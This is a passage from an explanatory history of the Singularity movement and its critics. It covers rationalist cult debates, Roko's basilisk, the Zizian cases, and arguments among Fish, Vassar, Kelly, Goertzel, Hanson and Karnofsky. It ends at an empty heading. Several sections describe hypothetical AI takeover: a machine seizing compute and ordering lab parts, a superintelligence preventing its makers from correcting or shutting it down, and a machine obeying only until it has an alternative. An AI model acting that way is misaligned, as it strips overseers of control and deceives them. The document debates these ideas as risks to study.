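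Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, set up Way of the Future in 2015 to promote the worship of a godhead based on AI. He closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its money, about $175,000, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. In 2023 he told Bloomberg that he was reviving it and that a couple of thousand people were involved. Even if his count is right, that is tiny compared with the readership of Kurzweil's bestsellers.

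These groups show that people can build a religion on the hope of superintelligence, but a person can have that hope without joining one. Similarly, people have built religions around flying saucers, but most people who think there may be life on other planets never joined one.

### A message at 20:45

A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 resembled a religious mission, although it had no church. Its organisers asked followers to send "Singularity messages" to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier. In a sample message, they promised a nanobot revolution and a technological utopia. The organisers treated 2045 as a deadline and wrote that greater awareness would make the Singularity happen sooner.

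The hour has no practical purpose and repeats the sacred date, which makes the request look like a ritual. But secular campaigns do similar things, as when environmentalists ask people to turn off their lights for Earth Hour at 8:30 on a Saturday evening in March. Awareness could also speed up a technology by ordinary means, if it attracted money and researchers. And a request is weaker evidence than a habit, because followers may have ignored it.

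The page embarrassed users of LessWrong, the website at the centre of the rationalist community, which grew partly out of the Singularity Institute. One user cited it as proof that some enthusiasts were behaving very religiously, and noted that the group's administrators included Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Institute, and Aubrey de Grey, a well-known researcher on ageing. Another hoped that the two men had joined only for publicity and had then been made administrators. A third was less bothered by people who treated the Singularity as the Rapture than by those who treated it as a retirement plan and an excuse to achieve nothing.

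### What the rationalists' surveys found

More than 3,000 people took part in LessWrong's 2016 survey of its readers, and 84.2% of those who answered the question about religion held no religious views. Only 29.9% came from non-religious families, so most had a religious background and many had evidently left it. That could make them wary of joining another religion or leave them missing what they had in the old one. Atheism does not rule out sectarian behaviour, as the Democratic Workers Party shows.

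Their forecasts are more revealing. In the 2014 survey, the median date for the Singularity was 2090, and a quarter of respondents chose 2150 or later. Respondents were about 28 on average, so the typical one would be over a hundred by the median date. People waiting for imminent salvation would presumably have chosen an earlier date. When asked which disaster was most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100, more respondents chose an engineered pandemic than a hostile AI, although Yudkowsky, who founded the site, had spent his adult life warning about AI.

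Both surveys relied on volunteers and included casual readers as well as people whose whole social life was in the community. Respondents also gave their dates before the advances of the past few years, and might give much earlier ones now.

The community has rituals. Since 2011 some of its members have celebrated a "Secular Solstice" each December, with songs and speeches, while the organisers gradually darken the room and then bring back the light. Raymond Arnold, who started it, openly borrowed from religious services because he thought atheists were missing something valuable. Of the community's rituals, this is the most like a religious one, although it happens only once a year and nobody has to go.

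### Yudkowsky on how causes become cults

In 2007, Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about the danger of groups becoming cults. In *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, he argued that people naturally divide the world into insiders and outsiders and think too well of the insiders. Any group with a goal will therefore drift towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it, much as a refrigerator has to keep using power to stay cold. He thought it more useful to ask what a group's members were doing to resist becoming a cult than to ask whether it was one.

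Another of the essays, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, explains how a group can grow more fanatical without anyone changing their mind. If five members are 90% sure of a doctrine and five are 50% sure, the average is 70%. If the five doubters leave after a disappointment, the average rises to 90%, and anyone who begins to doubt after that has nobody left to agree with. Yudkowsky concluded that groups should put up with dissenters, even annoying ones.

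In 2010, LessWrong users argued about whether the Institute resembled a cult, in a thread asking why anyone should believe its claims. The thread came to include a dismissal of Yudkowsky as a high school dropout who had never written a program and was starting a church. A defender called this a string of insults and asked how a fiercely atheist group could be religious. Another user replied that Yudkowsky's awareness of cultish behaviour did not mean that the Institute avoided it, but also thought people used the word "cult" too freely. A third compared the Institute with doomsday cults, whose frightened members spread the fear by warning their friends.

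Few sects would host that discussion on their own website. Years later, however, a LessWrong moderator warned a user who kept calling the site a cult that moderators would probably act if he carried on. The moderator objected to the lack of any argument and said he did not want to shut down disagreement automatically. Many forums have a similar rule, but it leaves moderators to decide which accusations count as arguments. Another user in the same discussion defended part of the complaint, writing that anxiety about AI had made it harder for people there to look for evidence against their views.

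### Roko's basilisk

The community's most notorious episode began in July 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A benevolent superintelligence would prevent enormous suffering, so it would want people to have built it as early as possible.
2. It could not change the past, but people living before it could try to predict what it would do. If they expected it to punish those who had failed to help, some of them would help.
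3. It would therefore have a reason to carry out the punishment, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of the guilty.
4. The threat can only influence people who have heard of it, so merely reading the argument puts the reader in danger.

The last step gave the idea its name, because a basilisk is a legendary creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

The third step is the weakest. By the time the machine exists, everyone has already helped or not, and torturing those who didn't would use up resources without making its creation happen any sooner. The threat makes sense only if the machine is bound to carry it out and people in the past can reliably predict this. Nobody can make such a prediction about a machine that nobody has designed. There is also no reason to threaten people who refuse to give in to threats of this kind.

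The argument resembles Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, reasoned that even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, so it is prudent to believe in God. The standard objection is that some other god might punish believers and reward everyone else, so both belief and disbelief carry a chance of infinite gain or loss. A different superintelligence might likewise punish the people who helped to build Roko's.

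Yudkowsky deleted the post, wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, and banned the subject from the site for about five years. The ban made the basilisk famous. He later explained that he had never accepted the argument and was angry that Roko had published something Roko himself thought would harm people. Some critics suspected that the basilisk was a trick to frighten people into donating to the Institute, like the medieval sale of indulgences. But a fundraiser using the threat would have publicised it, and Yudkowsky tried to suppress it.

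The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats the affair as an example of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns among people who would reject the label. She traces what the thought experiment took from older religious arguments and examines how the forum reacted. She focuses on the idea of the Singularity as a being with its own intentions, and on the irony that the idea took hold among people who contrasted their rationality with the folly of "Goddists".

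The reading fits those who were terrified, but it fits the wider community less well, since some members noticed the likeness themselves and joked that they had already heard this one at Sunday school. In the 2016 survey, about seven in ten of those who gave an opinion rejected Roko's argument, and only about one in twenty accepted it without reservation. Around a fifth said they had felt some anxiety about it, though more than half of those added that they worried about everything. With so few fully accepting it, the argument is a poor candidate for the community's creed. Yudkowsky's ban is better evidence for the critics, because it shows a founder using his authority to forbid a topic.

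### The Zizians

The worst conduct linked to the community involves a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom police and prosecutors describe as its leader. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describes the members as very bright young computer scientists who seem to hold extreme views on AI, gender identity, veganism and animal rights. LaSota came out of the rationalist community and turned against it. In 2019 police arrested her and three others who were protesting in robes and masks outside a rationalist retreat in California.

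Six people have since died in events that the authorities connect with the group.

| Event | Who faces charges | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a California landlord, in which a member died (2022) | Two members | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
| Killing of Richard and Rita Zajko in Pennsylvania (December 2022) | Their daughter Michelle | Charged with murder in June 2026; she denies it |
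| Killing of the same landlord (January 2025) | Another member | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
| Shootout in Vermont that killed the border agent David Maland and a member, Felix Bauckholt (January 2025) | Teresa Youngblut | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty |

The evidence is still largely untested. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* reported that the prosecutor in the case against Michelle Zajko admitted "we don't have a smoking gun". He relied instead on accumulated details, including shell casings from her Vermont backyard that matched those at the scene. Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself, according to WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

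Youngblut's lawyer has questioned the accuracy of the police accounts of the shootout (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). In September 2026 the court held the first hearing in her case in more than a year. The judge was worried about delays in sharing evidence and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

Police arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, in Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks on his property. The three faced state charges of trespassing and of possessing guns and drugs. Maryland suspended its case against LaSota in August, according to Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, a partisan article hostile to the group. She will represent herself against a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive, Fenton (2026) reported on 12 November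 in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*. She has pleaded not guilty and could spend up to 15 years in prison. Nobody has charged her over any of the deaths, as Moise (2026) notes in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*.

LaSota's lawyers told the court that she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. Some of the group's reported conduct fits the tests for a cult. The prosecutor in Pennsylvania said that Zajko became estranged from her parents the same year she became involved with the group. The defendants are also loyal to one another. WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes a hearing at which all three denied needing protection from one another, though close friends who believed themselves innocent might do the same.

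According to Moise, LaSota's lawyer complained to the court in October that the prison was not providing vegan meals, which she said her client needed for her health and religious beliefs. The religious claim may be sincere, but American law gives special protection to prisoners' religious diets, so a lawyer has good reason to make it.

### Why did small sects form near the community?

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, interviewed members of several of its troubled offshoots for a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk. These groups included the Zizians, the only violent one, and Leverage Research, whose staff spent long hours examining one another's psychology.

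Brennan thought the community's founding texts were partly responsible. Yudkowsky's essays promise an art of thinking that could make a person far more effective and help save the world. Readers who came to California hoping to learn it found ordinary people with ordinary problems, and some then followed anyone who claimed to know the real art. The belief that humanity's survival was at stake made extreme demands seem reasonable. So did the habit, which rationalists admire, of acting on an argument's conclusion even when it sounds absurd.

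How people lived mattered as well as what they believed. The unhealthy groups tended to be small and isolated, and a member might depend on the same few people for work, housing and friendship. Someone can stop reading LessWrong without losing any of these, but a person whose employer, landlord and partner all belong to one group could lose a job, a home and a relationship at once by leaving. Brennan found that people were safer when their work had concrete results that could prove them wrong.

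An insider wrote this account from interviews, and people who have left a group may remember it as worse or better than it was. The account is still more useful than the accusation alone, because it predicts where the next sect is likely to appear.

### What a violent splinter group can show

A rough calculation casts doubt on the claim, sometimes made by members of the community, that the Zizians are just a few disturbed individuals who could have come from anywhere. If the community had 5,000 members, somewhat more than answered the 2016 survey, they would commit about one murder every three years at the average American rate of about six per 100,000 people a year. Prosecutors attribute four killings to the Zizians in a little over two years.

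But if prosecutors are right, one group of perhaps a dozen people was behind all four killings, so they count as a single piece of evidence. One such group could appear by chance in almost any community. To find out whether rationalist ideas make such groups more likely, researchers would need to count the sects that formed around other communities of similar size and age, such as student political movements or meditation centres. Brennan's several examples make chance a less convincing explanation, but they lack a comparison group.

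The killings are even weaker evidence about the other members. Several thousand people read the same essays and hurt nobody, and LaSota's group regarded the community's leading institutions as enemies. A splinter group can still expose a weakness in the ideas or social life it came from, even if it isn't typical of them.

The killings are also not evidence for or against the claim that superintelligence is coming. A LessWrong user compared the Zizians' ideas with the early craze for radioactivity, when doctors prescribed radium as a medicine. Nuclear reactors work even though those patients were foolish to trust radium and some of them died from it.

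### Expecting superintelligence and worshipping it

Belief in superintelligence has spread far beyond any group that could be called a sect. In a study by Michael Latzer, a media researcher in Zurich, 45% of Swiss internet users said they believed in a future superintelligence, the broadcaster SRF reported. A quarter of regular ChatGPT users expected the technology to make overtaking biological evolution possible. SRF presented both figures as signs of a quasi-religious faith in the future.

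The wording of the first figure is ambiguous. SRF's German phrase, "glauben an", works like "believe in" in English. It can mean thinking that something exists or will exist, as with life on other planets, or trusting in it, as with God. Someone who expects a superintelligence does not necessarily worship it, and may long for it, dread it or hardly ever think about it.

A survey of worship would have to ask about conduct, such as whether people pray to a future machine, give money to hasten its arrival, meet others to celebrate it, or avoid friends who doubt it. Expecting such a machine is not enough to make someone a follower, since nearly half of Switzerland's internet users expect one and most of them had never heard of the movement.

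Latzer's main worry is more plausible and doesn't depend on calling the movement a religion. He fears that people who credit algorithms with almost unlimited power will stop thinking critically about them. Researchers could test this by giving people wrong answers from a chatbot and a way to check them, then seeing whether those who expect superintelligence are less likely to notice the mistakes.

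## Why did engineers object to the Singularity Institute's theoretical work?

Some engineers cared less about whether the Singularity movement resembled a religion than about whether it was building anything. The clearest record of their complaint is a 2009 debate between Greg Fish, a software analyst who wrote the blog Weird Things, and Michael Vassar, the president of the Singularity Institute. Vassar had read some of Fish's posts and offered to reply. In his introduction, Fish wrote that Vassar worked in "high brow theory", while he himself was concerned with "practical implementation" for clients.

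This was a small debate on one blog, and neither man could speak for a whole profession, but it is useful because each answered the other point by point. They agreed on more than Fish's labels suggest. Vassar told Fish that many of his criticisms of Kurzweil were valid, and Fish thought the Singularity was plausible and worth pursuing.

### Money, uploading and missing details

Fish and Vassar first argued about money. Fish had written that making people immortal by 2045, as Kurzweil predicted, would take tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars of research. Vassar agreed, but thought the world would spend the money anyway. He assumed that half of all research spending over the next 36 years would go to relevant fields such as biotechnology and computer science, and that a tenth of that half would pay for relevant work. On Weird Things, he put the total at "nearly a trillion dollars".

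A tenth of a half is a twentieth, so a trillion dollars of relevant work implies about $20 trillion of research altogether, or roughly $550 billion a year. The estimate could be badly wrong and Vassar's point would still hold. If only a hundredth of the work in those fields were relevant, the relevant work would still total about $100 billion, which is within Fish's range.

Fish did not dispute the arithmetic, but he replied that related research is not the same as directed research. Thousands of projects in nanotechnology and computer science have nothing to do with AI, and he thought laboratories would need decades of funding specifically for turning people into immortal machines.

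History gives some support to both men. Chipmakers developed graphics processors mainly for video games, and AI researchers later found that they were very good at training neural networks. Research can therefore turn out to be relevant without anyone planning it, but somebody still had to adapt the chips to the new purpose. Vassar showed that a shortage of money need not prevent the future Kurzweil predicted, but he did not show that anyone would combine the necessary research by 2045.

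The second round was about mind uploading, which Fish thought unrealistic because brains and computers work so differently. Writing on Weird Things, Vassar accepted the difference but argued that it didn't matter, because a brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. If the original brain wants steak, he argued, an accurate simulation will at least respond to its inputs as though it wanted steak.

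Fish argued that a simulated brain would need sensory input, which programmers would have to supply. If the simulation were conscious, which Fish doubted, crashing the computer might amount to homicide, so ethical rules would limit what researchers could do with it. Programmers would also have to build the simulation from their own understanding of the brain, which might be wrong, so a doctor would need to check the results against real brains before trusting them.

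None of this refutes Vassar's claim that uploading is possible in principle, but such a claim is of little use to an engineer. A computer could in principle simulate every molecule in a thunderstorm, yet forecasters cannot say exactly where lightning will strike next week.

In the last round, Vassar objected on Weird Things to Fish's remark that Kurzweil "doesn't bother with the details". Vassar said that Kurzweil had written a heavily referenced book of six or seven hundred pages and could not be expected to list the hundreds of thousands of inventions that the future he predicted would need. Fish answered that his own job was to turn ideas into requirements and design specifications, and that a long book can still be vague about what a system has to do.

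People can state a project's requirements before anyone has invented the means to meet them. In 1961 President Kennedy called for the United States to land a man on the Moon and bring him home by the end of the decade, although nobody had yet designed the spacecraft. Someone proposing to upload a mind could likewise specify which features of each neuron a scan must record, how accurately, and what test the copy must pass. Vassar had a good reason for not having the inventions, but he did not answer the complaint about requirements.

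All three rounds were mostly about Kurzweil and hardly touched on Friendly AI, the Institute's own subject. When Vassar complained that Fish had treated the Singularity Summit as one of Kurzweil's businesses, Fish pointed to Kurzweil's seat on the board and his place in the advertising.

### Why thinking faster might not be enough

Fish's point about checking simulations against real brains is part of a wider objection. The writer Kevin Kelly coined the title of *Thinkism* to name the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve problems just by thinking about them. He quoted a scenario from Singularity enthusiasts in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold. It then emails orders to laboratories, and two days later it has the parts for a molecular machine.

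Kelly thought a machine smarter than people might well exist by 2045, but predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. No reader, however intelligent, could learn how to stop ageing from the existing papers alone. Someone has to run new experiments, and cells and patients may take months or years to respond. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

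This is the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad later described, and a simple calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose that a fraction w of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments and the rest goes on thinking. If a machine thinks k times faster and the experiments take as long as before, the whole project runs 1/(w + (1 − w)/k) times faster. These are the results for a ten-year project and a machine that thinks 1,000 times faster than people do:

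| Share of time spent waiting | Overall gain in speed | New length of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 times | About 5 years |
| A tenth | 9.9 times | About 1 year |
| A hundredth | 91 times | About 40 days |

Yudkowsky had argued that the laws of physics would allow a brain to run a million times faster than a human one. But if half of the project's time is spent waiting, even thinking a million times faster would at most double its speed.

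The calculation assumes the machine would run the same experiments as people, one after another. A better thinker might choose more informative experiments, run many at once or, as one of Kelly's readers suggested, replace some with simulations. If these changes cut five years of waiting to six months, the ten-year project would take about six months.

Protein folding, the example in the scenario Kelly quoted, has since provided some evidence for both views. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It did not need a new experiment for each protein, but DeepMind had trained it on well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had spent about fifty years collecting.

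Kelly's objection is strongest for medicine and weaker for software, where an AI can run its experiments on a computer. Many of these experiments finish within hours, though training a large model can take months. Kelly also told readers they could "relax", but that does not follow from his argument. A machine that needed decades to cure ageing could do serious damage much sooner, because harming people takes less research.

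### Would the change be sudden?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital contracts, had friends in the movement. He accepted that computers help improve later computers, as they had since the first compilers. But in 2011 he called the Singularity incoherent and "basically a religious idea", partly because of his own experience with machine learning.

Szabo had worked extensively with evolutionary algorithms, which improve a design by varying it repeatedly and keeping the best versions. These algorithms need a simulation to score each version. Engineers can simulate electric circuits well, so the method had produced some useful circuits. However, after about twenty years of work on one form of it, the computer scientist John Koza had produced only about twenty useful inventions. Computers cannot simulate most of the real world accurately, so Szabo expected larger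 gains in the few areas they can simulate, smaller gains elsewhere, and no runaway gains.

He also expected specialised machines to beat general ones, as specialised workers do in a modern economy. A program that assumes nothing about its problem has to search an enormous number of possibilities, whereas a program built for one job can use what its designers already know. The forecast was reasonable in 2011, but the success of general-purpose chatbots since then counts against it. His argument about simulation has held up better, because AI has made some of its fastest progress in games, programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an attempt has worked.

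Szabo shared Naam's objection that growth cannot continue without limit, but a reader replied that the physical limits on computing are so high that they might as well be infinite.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks described the Singularity as "a period" rather than a single point in time. The difference matters to engineers because, during a long period of gradual improvement, people can find out what goes wrong with each generation of machines and fix it in the next. The Institute's theorists doubted that people would get the chance to make such corrections.

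### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI. The association asked the panel to consider what successes AI might have, when they might come and what problems they would bring. Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

AAAI's page *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the machine learning researchers Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell and the roboticist Sebastian Thrun. None were from the Singularity Institute. In February 2009, 19 of the 25 met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

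Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panellists wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to draw attention to problems people could already work on, including privacy, criminal uses of AI, and who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

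But they also saw value in research on verifying how complex systems will behave, to avoid surprises. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. The Institute could have endorsed both proposals.

Horvitz and Selman gave little explanation of why an intelligence explosion was unlikely. They mentioned that AI researchers found the field's progress somewhat disappointing, which is a reason to expect a long wait but not a safe result. When someone later asked the panellist David McAllester whether the group had made progress in sharing its reasons, he replied that people should not dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades. He added that he was "trying my very hardest to make it happen". Horvitz told an interviewer that he had "mixed feelings" about the Singularity.

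The panel is therefore good evidence that leading researchers in 2009 saw no emergency, but much weaker evidence that they had found a flaw in Good's argument. In *INTELLIGENCE EXPLOSION*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that most of them thought the warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their outlook within five years.

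The complaint that distant dangers distract people from present ones continued after the panel. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, made it in *Future of AI 5* (2016), where he called belief in the Singularity "science expressing itself as religion". Google's purchase of DeepMind had prompted many prophecies about AI and doom, but Lawrence wrote that DeepMind's first misstep was failing to be open about its agreement with a London hospital over the data of 1.6 million patients.

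Lawrence was right that a privacy problem deserved attention even if superintelligence was far away. His example doesn't show that worrying about superintelligence caused people to neglect privacy, and the Institute's few theorists would probably not have been studying hospital records otherwise. Whether a distant danger deserves work now also depends on how long a solution would take. If making a superintelligence safe requires thirty years of research, starting ten years before one is built would be too late.

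### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2010, in another blog post, *the technological singularity, revisited again*, Fish advised the Institute to team up with colleges and pay for their AI and medical projects. He argued that it had "nothing to lose", because at worst it would have contributed to human knowledge. The Institute's researchers saw a great risk to everyone, because faster progress could bring forward a superintelligence that nobody knew how to make safe.

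Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, knew this view from working with the Institute. He was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think about as wide a range of problems as a person can. He had once praised Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as the "most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in many years. In 2008 the Institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and he became the Institute's director of research. The partnership weakened after Vassar took over the Institute, which later decided that OpenCog was outside its focus.

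By October 2010, people influenced by the Institute were telling Goertzel that they hoped OpenCog would fail, because otherwise it would kill everybody. He answered in an essay that IEET republished. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the belief that anyone who develops advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause the end of the human race. He wrote that he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from what the Institute's supporters had said and published:

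1. A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would probably drift away from them quickly.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so rapidly that people cannot stop it. Enthusiasts call this a "hard takeoff".
4. A hard takeoff that does not begin with a provably friendly design will very probably produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist.

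Goertzel found the first premise plausible but was much more doubtful about the rest. He argued that human values have changed repeatedly and seem fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had obviously matched the intelligence of a very smart person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual.

He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Such a proof would depend on assumptions about the physical world that physicists may later revise, and on a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody has. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might come close to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

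Instead he proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. People could develop a theory from the results and then decide whether to continue, pause or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He thought delay was dangerous too, since many people die every day and an advanced AGI might cure their diseases.

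Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument was fair. The Institute mainly produced theory, so it was reasonable to expect it to write down its central argument in one place. Some LessWrong users agreed, and one suspected that an answer existed but was "buried under hundreds of posts about marginal issues". Still, an argument can be correct even if its supporters have explained it badly. Goertzel's evidence that values are robust was also limited to human history, in which everyone had a human brain.

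Goertzel's view of takeoffs creates a problem for his plan. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020), he said that an AGI as intelligent as humans could "rapidly become massively more generally intelligent". If he is right, researchers might study robot toddlers for years and then have very little time to study the machine that could harm them.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, began with points on which he and Goertzel agreed, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course. One LessWrong reader could not understand why Goertzel seemed unalarmed by his own project when he also seemed to consider it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value.

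In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that anyone would find a way to guarantee friendliness, but they denied that people had to choose between holding back AGI and "plunging recklessly into the complete unknown". On this view, a builder should try to improve the odds and accept that some risk will remain. That may seem sensible to someone who puts the remaining risk at 1% but not to someone who puts it at 50%, and neither Goertzel nor the Institute had a reliable way to measure it.

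Goertzel had named Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil as knowledgeable futurists who also rejected the Scary Idea, but by 2014 Bostrom's views gave Goertzel much less support. In *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) described Bostrom as arguing that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and needed heavy regulation. Bostrom even considered restricting work on advanced AI to a few researchers with government approval.

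### Hanson's response

Robin Hanson, the economist who had debated Yudkowsky about sudden takeoffs, replied to Goertzel in Overcoming Bias' *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He was "also not big on friendly AI", but for different reasons. He doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. Even if it could, he thought its creators had only a remote chance of constraining it with a provably friendly design. He thought it even less likely that the design would come from a small team that kept its work secret for fear of helping reckless rivals.

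All three conditions must hold, so their probabilities multiply. Hanson gave no figures, but if each condition had a one-in-ten chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, a small, secretive team would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving the world this way.

Hanson thought it fairly likely that economic growth would speed up greatly and suddenly, and that most future intelligence would belong to machines. He also thought uncontrolled competition would inevitably produce creatures whose values differ from ours. In that sense, he wrote, he expected "a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI". He saw little point in trying to prevent it soon, because our values already differ from our ancestors' and a world government powerful enough to stop the change seemed riskier to him than the change itself.

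He later explained why he thought a hard takeoff was so unlikely. According to notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), a charitable funder, he believed that the brain performs a great many different tasks, so a few brilliant insights would not be enough to improve a machine at all of them. The funder thought that a few insights might instead produce a machine that was very good at learning, which could then acquire the complexity for itself.

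The large language models of the 2020s are some evidence for the funder's view, because a fairly simple training method produced very complicated systems with many abilities. But developing them took years, huge amounts of human writing and a lot of computing power, which is very different from a month's work in a basement.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson also said it was too early to put much effort into the risks of AI, since people would know more about the problem later and could use the resources for something else in the meantime. This is good advice if the warning comes early enough for people to use what they learn, and Goertzel's plan depends on the same condition.

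### The case for theory before building

The Institute's answer was that engineers cannot safely use trial and error on a superintelligence. An aircraft designer can build a prototype, crash it, find the fault and build a better one. That works because people survive the crash and the next aircraft flies under much the same conditions. The Institute's case was that superintelligence would be different:

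1. A machine far more intelligent than its makers could stop them from correcting it or switching it off, so the first serious mistake might be permanent.
2. Tests on a weaker machine might not reveal how a stronger one would behave because, as Bostrom also argued, a machine may obey people only while it has no alternative.
3. People therefore need to understand why a design will stay safe before they build it.

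Yudkowsky was more worried about AI researchers causing a disaster by mistake than on purpose. He wrote that few people would push a button if they clearly knew it would cause a global catastrophe, but he feared that some might feel confident the button did something else.

Testing also gives limited assurance even when a machine has no reason to deceive anyone. A system that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row, so engineers who see 300 passes cannot confidently rule out that failure rate. A 1% failure rate might be acceptable in a spam filter, but not in a machine that could kill everyone.

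Theory can also correct mistakes without anyone building a superintelligence. Goertzel had wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. In the comments on Hanson's post, a reader pointed out that a program can store its goal in one place and solve problems in another, as a pocket calculator does. Programmers could improve the problem-solving part indefinitely without making the goal any kinder. This shows that intelligence alone cannot guarantee kindness, though it does not prove that real AGIs would be built that way.

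These are strong reasons not to rely on testing alone, but they do not show that theorists can succeed without it. A proof about a machine that nobody has built must assume something about how the machine will work, and the proof may be useless if engineers build the machine differently. In a critical 2012 review, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky questioned whether the Institute was the right group to do the work.

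*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post, argued that the theorists could also finish too late, because builders who ignored friendliness would probably beat anyone who insisted on proving it first. The post said that work on a provable design could still be worthwhile, even with little hope of success, if a hard takeoff were certain to come very soon after the first AGIs, but that nobody knew whether this was true. It urged the Institute to give builders theoretical insights to use in their own safety mechanisms.

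Goertzel's plan, by contrast, assumes that machines will pass through the human level slowly. If they take decades, researchers can find many dangerous faults while they are still able to fix them, and a theory developed alongside those machines will probably be better than one written in advance. But most of the experiments will have been on systems too weak to show those faults if machines pass through that level in a few weeks. In 2010 nobody had built a machine anywhere near the human level, so neither the builders nor the theorists could measure how long machines would take to pass through it.

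## What did the Institute's theoretical work achieve?

GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities for donors, received repeated requests to assess the Singularity Institute. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in a 2010 blog post that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the Institute was a strong choice for a donor, and in 2012 he explained why at length.

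### Karnofsky's objections

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky argued that even a carefully designed Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the Institute had built a superintelligence with a friendly "utility function", the score the machine is designed to maximize. He also supposed that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked the argument for its safety and found no fault. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%.

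The argument might contain an unnoticed error, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the machine might misunderstand the world. Karnofsky quoted a LessWrong user, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still make mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for his 90% estimate. His main reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

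Karnofsky thought the Institute had also overlooked a safer kind of machine. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. He called such a program a "tool". An "agent" makes the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so he expected they could build a very intelligent machine that only gave advice. They could then use its advice to work out how to make an agent safe.

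Finally, Karnofsky doubted that the Institute could foresee what future AI would be like. If AI improved gradually, better tools might make existing theories useless before anyone needed them. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He also thought it over 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

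Karnofsky's criticisms of the organisation were just as serious. The staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but had few impressive achievements to show for it. They spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training, and published little theory. Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil supported the Institute, but Karnofsky found no statement from either endorsing its particular views. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the Institute, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget.

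Some supporters told Karnofsky that the Institute deserved money even if its chance of saving humanity was tiny. He rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar did too.

### The Institute's reply

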